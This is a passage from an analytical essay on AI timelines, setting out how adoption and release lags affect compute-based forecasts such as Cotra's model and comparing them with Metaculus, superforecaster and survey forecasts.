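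Weak productivity growth just after the release of AGI would therefore be poor evidence that firms were ignoring it. If every firm followed the example's path in the same years, the economy would grow by 33% in the third year and briefly pass Cotra's benchmark, but if firms reached their 20% gain at different times over two decades, the gain would add only about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

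### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the historical pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products along with the changes in firms, laws and habits that follow. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI methods wouldn't cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect the whole process to take decades.

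Safety sets one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. A sepsis detection tool made by the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

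Another limit is that some skills have to be learned on the job. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement let developers test in only slightly harder conditions. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system might have to learn it separately in each workplace.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that AI systems couldn't remove these limits by improving their own design, because the obstacles are outside the systems. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They accepted, however, that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.

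### The case for a few years

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can immediately ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without the hospital's permission. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

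The two sides disagree even about how doctors use AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is too large to be explained by timing, and probably comes mostly from which doctors the surveys reached and what they counted as use.

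Adopting AI may also require less reorganisation than adopting electric motors did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the motor, whereas a lawyer can instruct a language model much as they would a paralegal. AI can also do some of the remaining adjustment itself, such as drafting new procedures or moving old software to new systems, as Claude already does for Anthropic's engineers. This shortens the J-curve's unproductive years, though a firm may still need legal permission or political support.

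The AI Futures Project also rejects self-driving cars as evidence that deployment will be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it attributes the long wait for self-driving cars to the amount of data today's AI needs, which could fall.

The AI Futures Project's most important argument is that AI companies don't need anyone else to adopt their systems. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work on research immediately. If this research produces superintelligence, the companies can use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses will face more barriers, especially where firms need robots or rebuilt factories, but thinks advanced AI will help overcome these too.

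### Where the two sides differ

Both sides expect some users to resist adopting AI for a long time. They disagree more deeply about whether its wider effects could arrive suddenly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra worried that AI companies would use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that its effects on everyone else would come late and suddenly. Narayanan answered that those effects would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies.

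Cotra thought they were partly asking different questions. How long AI takes to replace the last human job depends on the most conservative employers, but it could have explosive consequences somewhere much sooner, particularly through harmful use, because criminals don't wait for regulatory approval. Her growth benchmark falls between the two. The world economy could double in two and a half years while some hospitals still refused to use AI, but not if only AI laboratories used it.

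The two did agree that evidence from inside AI companies would matter. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine finding that AI systems there were leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Slow adoption outside these companies wouldn't settle the argument in his favour, because in Cotra's scenario AI also has little effect there until late.

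### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to include any business function, which accounts for some of the rise to about 18% by the end of 2025.

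Under the survey question's original wording, the share of American firms using AI doubled about every 16 or 17 months. If that continued, half of them would be using AI by late 2028. That would be far faster than electrification, but the survey counts a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. The speed at which firms start using AI is therefore weak evidence of how soon they will reorganise.

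Adoption looks smaller when measured by hours of use, although the best-known figures are now old. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made each of those hours 25% more productive. If people had used the same systems for every working hour, with the same benefit, productivity would have risen by 25%, or 2.3% a year over ten years. The limited capabilities of 2024 systems therefore explained most of the gap to transformative growth, and wider adoption alone would not have closed it.

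Ease of use can also greatly affect how quickly people adopt a product. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. This change removed much of the delay in adoption while requiring users to learn almost nothing.

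The Remote Labor Index measures ability instead of adoption. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to complete, and counted how often the results were at least as good as the professionals' work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI could do almost none of these projects in 2025, so clients who didn't use it for them weren't slow to adopt it. Even at 41.3%, most results fall short and a client has to check every one. The adoption lag should be measured from when AI becomes reliable at a kind of work to when most buyers use it for that work, and AI isn't yet reliable at whole freelance projects.

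None of this had visibly changed the economy by spring 2026. In a May post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan described the journalist Derek Thompson's summary: economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This fits a long adoption lag, but it also fits the view that AI wasn't yet capable enough to have large effects. The J-curve predicts weak early figures in either case.

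### What forecasters expect five years after AGI

Metaculus asks its users what the world will look like five years after AGI, which gives a rough crowd estimate of the lag between a system's release and its economic effects. In 2026, the median forecast for the world's "real average annual GDP growth" was 7.41%, with an interquartile range of 3.38% to 11.6%. Only 35 people had forecast this, compared with 1,900 for the date of general AI.

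Growth of 7.4% a year would be more than double today's rate of about 3%, and the economy would double in less than ten years. But Cotra's benchmark for transformative AI is growth of about 32% a year, so under the crowd's median forecast, AI would not yet meet it five years after AGI.

We can convert this into a lag by assuming that growth is 3% when AGI arrives and rises by the same proportion every year. To go from 3% to 7.4% in five years, the growth rate has to increase by a factor of about 1.2 each year. At that pace, it reaches 32% after 13 years.

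| World growth five years after AGI | Time for the economy to double at that rate | Time from AGI to 32% growth, if the acceleration continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3.38% (a quarter of the probability is below this) | 21 years | About 100 years |
| 7.41% (median) | 10 years | 13 years |
| 11.6% (a quarter of the probability is above this) | 6 years | 9 years |

The 13 years depend on the assumed path, and slow adoption may not be the main reason the crowd's growth forecast is so far below 32%. The same site's median forecast, from 28 forecasters, is that 39.7% of Americans will be in work five years after AGI, compared with just under 60% in 2025. If a third of workers lose or leave their jobs within five years, many employers must have adopted AI by then. The two medians suggest that forecasters expect fairly fast adoption but think something else will hold back growth. However, the two questions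 have different forecasters, and the employment question is about the United States while the growth question is about the world.

Work that AI can't speed up could limit growth. Suppose AI makes people ten times as productive at half of all work and doesn't help with the other half, and that customers want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. What used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 5 = 55, so output can rise by about 80%. Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth. If growth would otherwise be about 3%, the total would be around 9% a year, even with complete adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a task is automated, its value tends to fall, and people move to the work that remains.

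The forecasters may also have a less capable system in mind than Cotra did, since a system can pass a set of tests for AGI and still lack skills that matter for growth. But the Metaculus crowd also expects superintelligence only 28 months after the first weakly general AI, which weakens this explanation. Fear of catastrophe also explains little, since Metaculus users give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

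Finally, the forecast may be closer to Cotra's benchmark than it looks. If users took "average annual" growth to mean the average over the five years since AGI, a median of 7.4% could include much faster growth near the end of that period. An economy that grew by 2% a year for four years and by 32% in the fifth would average 7.4%.

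## How much of the gap between model dates and crowd dates can delays explain?

Whether a delay lasts months or decades, applying it to a forecast takes very little arithmetic. If a working system always arrives exactly L years after someone can first afford to train it, then

chance of arrival by year t = chance of affordability by year t − L

With a five-year lag, a system can arrive by 2050 only if the compute was affordable by 2045. This moves the whole probability curve, including its median, five years later.

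In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's model, the chance that the compute is affordable is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Linear interpolation between 2030 and 2050 adds 1.95 percentage points a year, so the chance by 2045 is about 37% (47 − 5 × 1.95). The other values in this table come from the same method, applied between the other published points and starting from zero in 2020.

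| Lag | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| 2 years | 6% | 43% | 77% | 2054 |
| 5 years | 4% | 37% | 75% | 2057 |
| 10 years | 0% | 28% | 72% | 2062 |

A five-year lag always moves the median five years later. It also halves the cumulative probability for 2030, reduces it by about a fifth for 2050, and hardly changes it for 2100. If a system lacks only compute, the delay before release is probably about two years (the two-year row) or less. The ten-year row suits forecasts that count a system only once it is widely used.

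### When the lag is uncertain

Nobody knows the lag in advance. A forecaster can instead give each possible lag a probability, work out the chance of arrival for each one, and take the weighted average:

chance of arrival by year t = sum over all lags L of (probability of L × chance of affordability by year t − L)

For example, if the lag is equally likely to be two years or ten, the chance of arrival by 2050 is halfway between 43% and 28%, or about 35%. The next table combines invented lags with Cotra's affordability curve.

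| What the forecaster believes about the lag | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 years | 3% | 35% | 2058 |
| Equally likely to be 2 or 10 years | 3% | 35% | 2060 |
| 90% chance of 2 years, 10% chance of a wait that lasts beyond 2100 | 6% | 39% | 2063 |
| 75% chance of 3 years, 25% chance that a cheaper route works 10 years before the compute is affordable | 11% | 45% | 2053 |

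The first two rows have the same average lag and the same chances by 2030 and 2050. Their medians differ because the affordability curve flattens after 2052, adding only about 0.6 points a year, so it takes longer to make up for the cases with a ten-year wait.

A small chance of a very long delay moves the median more than a short delay that is certain. A certain delay of two years moves the median to 2054, and adding a 10% chance that some missing idea delays everything for the rest of the century moves it a further nine years. Approximating the curve with straight lines probably exaggerates this effect, because the real curve flattens gradually. Even so, the chance of a very long delay may matter more to the forecast than whether testing takes three months or nine.

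In the last row, the average lag is slightly negative. The chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 8% to 11%, while the chance by 2050 falls a little. Someone who thinks systems will usually arrive three years after the affordability date can therefore still give a higher chance of very early arrival than Cotra's model does.

All these averages assume that the lag doesn't depend on when the compute becomes affordable. Cotra doubted this, because a later affordability date leaves more time to gather data or find another approach.

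### Which gaps a delay widens

A positive lag moves the model's median later, which brings it closer to crowds with later dates and further from crowds with earlier ones. Epoch AI's review includes both kinds. One of its sources is AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, with a median of 2059 (AI Impacts later gave 2060). The numbers below are the model's median minus the crowd's, in years, so a negative number means the model's date is earlier.

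| Crowd forecast | Median | No lag | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2039 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 2059 | −7 | −5 | −2 | 3 |

The share of a gap that a lag explains is

L ÷ (crowd median − model median)

For the researchers, a two-year lag explains 2/7 of the gap, or 29%, and a five-year lag explains 71%. For Metaculus, a two-year lag explains 2 ÷ (−13), or −15%. The negative share means that the two forecasts disagree by more than their dates suggest, because the lag increases the difference to be explained from thirteen years to fifteen.

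The researchers were forecasting feasibility, not adoption, so the lag that applies to their date is short, perhaps a few months. Delays would explain the whole gap between the two medians only if the lag were seven years, and there is no reason in the question to assume one that long.

The rest of the probability curve gives another reason for doubt. If a fixed delay were the only difference, the researchers' dates would be later than the model's by the same number of years at every probability level. Their 10% date is 2029, two years before the model's 10% date. Their 40% date is 2050, about four years after the model's, and their 50% date is seven years after the model's. Their distribution is wider than the model's and has a later median.

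In the same check on Metaculus, the gaps grow in the other direction. The crowd reaches 10% six years before the model, 50% thirteen years before and 63% about twenty-four years before. The lag could be negative if cheaper routes usually succeed before the large training run, but it would still have to vary a great deal to turn one curve into the other.

Epoch AI also pooled the forecasts, weighting each by how much its staff trusted it. The pooled models had a median of 2089 and the pooled judgements a median of 2045. Epoch AI advised readers to take these averages with "an extra pinch of salt" because the definitions differed, but it did not correct for lags. Cotra's affordability dates had half the weight among the models, so adding a five-year lag to them would lower the models' pooled chance by 2050 from 27% to about 22%.

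That correction is small compared with the 44-year gap between the two pools. Most of the gap comes from models that don't forecast when anyone could pay for a training run, so their dates need no added lag for the steps after that. For instance, Davidson's earlier *Semi-informative priors* model estimates the chance of AGI mainly from how long researchers have tried without success, and puts it at only 11% by 2050.

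The judgements aren't independent of the models either. One of the five forecasts in the second pool is Cotra's 2040, which she derived from an updated version of her own model. Epoch AI found it unclear whether people with earlier dates rejected the models or accepted them but used different numbers. A tournament in the same year made it possible to test part of this question.

### Cotra's model with other people's numbers

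If forecasters accept a model's method but disagree about its inputs, running it with their inputs should give a date close to the one they forecast directly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Three of the tournament's questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's values.

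| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, which she raised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $10 million to $70 million |
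| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

The 2.5-year doubling time for spending is an average of Cotra's two-year doubling time and the slower growth she expected after 2040. The institute left her estimates of compute requirements unchanged.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
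|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| The end of each range that favours early dates | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| The end of each range that favours late dates | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Using the superforecasters' medians as inputs gives a 35% chance by 2070 and moves the median date about 38 years later. A lag would have to last about 14 years to lower the chance for 2050 as much as these inputs do.

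Spending makes the largest difference, followed by the price of compute. At first, the faster algorithmic progress that the superforecasters expect nearly compensates for both. The gap between affordable and required compute shrinks by a factor of about 2.0 a year with their figures and roughly 2.2 with Cotra's. But algorithms in the model improve more slowly as they approach a limit. After that, progress depends on spending and the price of compute, and each tenfold increase in affordable compute takes about nine years with the superforecasters' figures and about four with Cotra's.

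Some of the difference comes from the tournament's questions. Forecasters predicted a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also predicted progress in image-classification algorithms, which Cotra expected to be faster than progress on a transformative task. To allow for this, the institute tried assuming slower algorithmic progress than the superforecasters had predicted, and the results barely changed.

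The forecasters also made mistakes. One team admitted that five of its eight members had used faulty data on hardware prices, according to a summary that Hadshar quotes. The spending forecast behind the 2090 median was even further off. A doubling time of 8.4 years from $35 million implies that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. GPT-4.5 had already cost more than that by February 2025, less than three years after the forecast.

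The institute ran the same test on Epoch AI's Direct Approach. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' inputs moved that model's median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. Epoch AI had assumed that spending would grow by 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6–11%. The second test shows that the large shift isn't peculiar to Cotra's model, but it doesn't confirm that the tournament forecasts were right, because both tests use the same ones.

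### What the superforecasters forecast directly

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for their own forecasts of advanced AI. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. For transformative AI, which the survey defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year, the median was 3.75%. Both are far below the 35% that Cotra's model gave with the superforecasters' inputs. The experts' medians were higher, at 25% for AGI and 16% for transformative AI, but the 16% was still much lower than the 65% that the Direct Approach gave with their inputs.

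With the superforecasters' inputs, the compute has a 35% chance of being affordable by 2070, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance of existing by then. If a lag between affordability and AGI explained the whole difference, they would have expected a delay of about 28 years, since the chance of affordability reaches 13% in about 2042.

Other answers from the same tournament give very different lags. Hadshar's companion article on the tournament's AI timelines reports two forecasts that are more direct. One was for Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, and the other was for a single system that passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, solves programming problems and learns an Atari game. The next table shows the year in which affordability reaches the same probability as each forecast.

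| Event | Superforecasters' direct forecast | Year in which affordability reaches the same chance | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.75% by 2070 | About 2031 | 39 years |
| AGI, by the survey's definition | 13% by 2070 | About 2042 | 28 years |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 | About 2051 | −1 year |
| A single system passes the four tests | 50% by 2060 | About 2090 | −30 years |

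The implied lag ranges from 39 years to minus 30 years. No single belief about training, testing or adoption could produce all of these lags, so most of the difference between the model's output and the direct forecasts must have other causes. The superforecasters also didn't always expect AI later than their inputs implied. They put the chance of Bostrom's verdict by 2100 at 74.8%, higher than the 60% chance that anyone could afford the compute by then.

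### What the rest of the difference can contain

The most obvious candidate is the compute requirement, the one large input that the test didn't replace. Some of the tournament's teams recorded the argument that current AI research was a dead end and that AGI would need something better than deep learning. Someone who believes this should expect Cotra's training run to fail, or to need far more compute than she thought. With the superforecasters' figures for money and chips, each tenfold increase in the requirement can add nine years, so a modest disagreement about it could look like a delay of decades.

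The forecasters may also have allowed for events that Cotra's model leaves out. Some mentioned wars that could stop progress, although one team said an arms race might speed it up. Either possibility would affect the direct forecast but not the numbers the institute put into the model, except where forecasters had already allowed for a war in their answers on chip prices.

Definitions explain another part of the gap. In the survey, the same people, asked at the same time, gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 but fast growth only 3.75%. Slow adoption alone doesn't explain this difference, because fast growth should then have caught up by 2100, and the median chance of growth above 15% by that date was only 3%. Most superforecasters apparently doubted that AGI would ever produce such growth, so a lag is the wrong way to represent their view.

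That 3% also means that some of the 78 superforecasters must have contradicted themselves. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so if they had all answered both questions consistently, the median for 2100 couldn't have been lower than the median for 2070. Similarly, about 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, by the end of 2072.

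In the tournament, superforecasters who also took the later survey gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. Yet the survey's median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The different settings may have contributed to this discrepancy. Forecasters in the tournament discussed the questions in teams and had incentives to be accurate, while the survey had neither. The survey also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, when the release of ChatGPT was changing many people's views.

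Delays may still explain part of the gap. The forecasters could have expected the training run to start years after it became affordable, or expected regulators to delay the finished system. The institute never asked them about either possibility, so their answers don't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from such delays.

### How large the errors in growth rates were

The superforecasters' spending forecast made their date too late, and Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress did the same to hers. Astral Codex Ten traces her error to the study she relied on, which measured how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's results. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy and left less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were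 roughly right, and the weights on her anchors mattered surprisingly little. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with horizons of hours to days would hardly have changed the result.

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which changed two things, gives an idea of how much such errors matter. With its original settings, the online version of the model put full automation of the economy at about 2040, slightly earlier than Davidson's published median of 2043.

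His first change was to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, using Epoch AI's newer data. This alone moved the date to late 2034.

Crox's second change was to the compute requirement for AGI, which he inferred from what AI could already do. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and he allowed another factor of 100 between 1% and 20%. Crox judged that the best systems of 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Full automation would then take 200,000 times as much effective compute, so the requirement fell from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

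The two together gave late 2028. Crox then made three scenarios, two of which let growth slow as training runs became more expensive. They put full automation in 2026, in 2027–28 and in about 2035. The commonly quoted date of 2030 is roughly their mean. Better growth data therefore accounts for only about half of the ten-year change. The other half depends on a judgement about how much research AI could automate in 2024, which Crox thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

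Crox's growth rates also differ from those in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, although the retrospective draws on his work:

| Growth of effective compute a year | Crox | Astral Codex Ten | Years to close a ten-million-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 17.6 or 12.6 |
| Later data | 12-fold | 10.7-fold | 6.5 or 6.8 |

The later figures are nearly the same. In both, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Crox multiplied this by fourfold annual growth in training compute, and the retrospective by 3.6-fold growth. For a ten-million-fold shortfall, using one growth rate instead of the other changes the date by about four months.

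The earlier forecasts are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 comes from the starting settings of Davidson's model, in which world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it that goes to computing by 19%, and the share of computing that goes to AI training by 55%. Multiplied together, these give growth of 1.9-fold, and better software raises it to about 2.3-fold. Chips improve only very slowly in those settings. If they improved at the rate Cotra assumed, 2.5 would become about 3.3, so most of the difference from 3.6 probably comes from how each figure treats cheaper chips. (The retrospective's 3.6-fold forecast of effective compute has nothing to do with its 3.6-fold figure for actual compute. The two numbers happen to be the same.)

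Whichever figures a forecaster prefers, the errors were large compared with the usual time between training and release.

| Change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Measured delay before release, if only compute was missing | About 7 weeks to 2.5 years later |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model | About 38 years later |
| Superforecasters' inputs in the Direct Approach | 29 years later |
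| Crox's growth rates in Davidson's model | 5 to 6 years earlier |
| Crox's lower requirement in Davidson's model | 8 years earlier |
| Both of Crox's changes | About 11 years earlier |

When a model from 2020 or 2023 and a crowd disagreed by a decade or more, the model's inputs were much more likely than the delay to be the reason.

### Two years out of thirty, or out of four

A delay of a given length adds proportionally more to the wait when the forecast date is close. In 2020, Cotra's median was 32 years away, so a two-year delay would have made the wait 6% longer. At the end of 2026, a forecast for 2030 is less than four years away, so the same delay would make the wait at least 50% longer.

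Cotra's probability curve rises by about 2 percentage points a year before 2050, so a two-year lag takes about 4 points off the chance of arrival by then. As of October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 25% by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030, a rise of more than 9 points a year. If a compute model had the same curve for affordability, a two-year lag would lower the chance of arrival by November 2030 from 50% to about 31%.

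Faster growth means that other errors move the date by fewer years, but it doesn't shorten a lag such as seven months of testing. In the worked example of Cotra's model, with growth of 2.35-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moved the date by 2.7 years. At 10.7-fold growth, the same error moves it by less than a year. A two-year lag has the same effect as a five- or sixfold error in the requirement at the slower rate, and as an error of more than a hundredfold at the faster rate.

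Errors in the growth rate also matter less, because developers have a smaller shortfall to make up. Suppose they are still short by a factor of 10,000. At 10.7-fold growth a year, they make up the shortfall in 3.9 years. At half that rate, 5.35-fold, they need 5.5 years. The error shifts the date by about a year and a half, which is less than a two-year lag.

The lag can also either widen or narrow the gap, depending on which date is earlier. The Metaculus crowd's date was earlier than Cotra's 2052, so any delay widened the gap. If a compute model now gives 2030 as the year in which someone could train the system, most of the forecasts that differ from it are later, so a delay narrows the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for example, has an overall median of about 2057 for a commercially available system, which is about 27 years later. A two-year lag explains two of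 those years, and a five-year lag would still leave about 22 unexplained.
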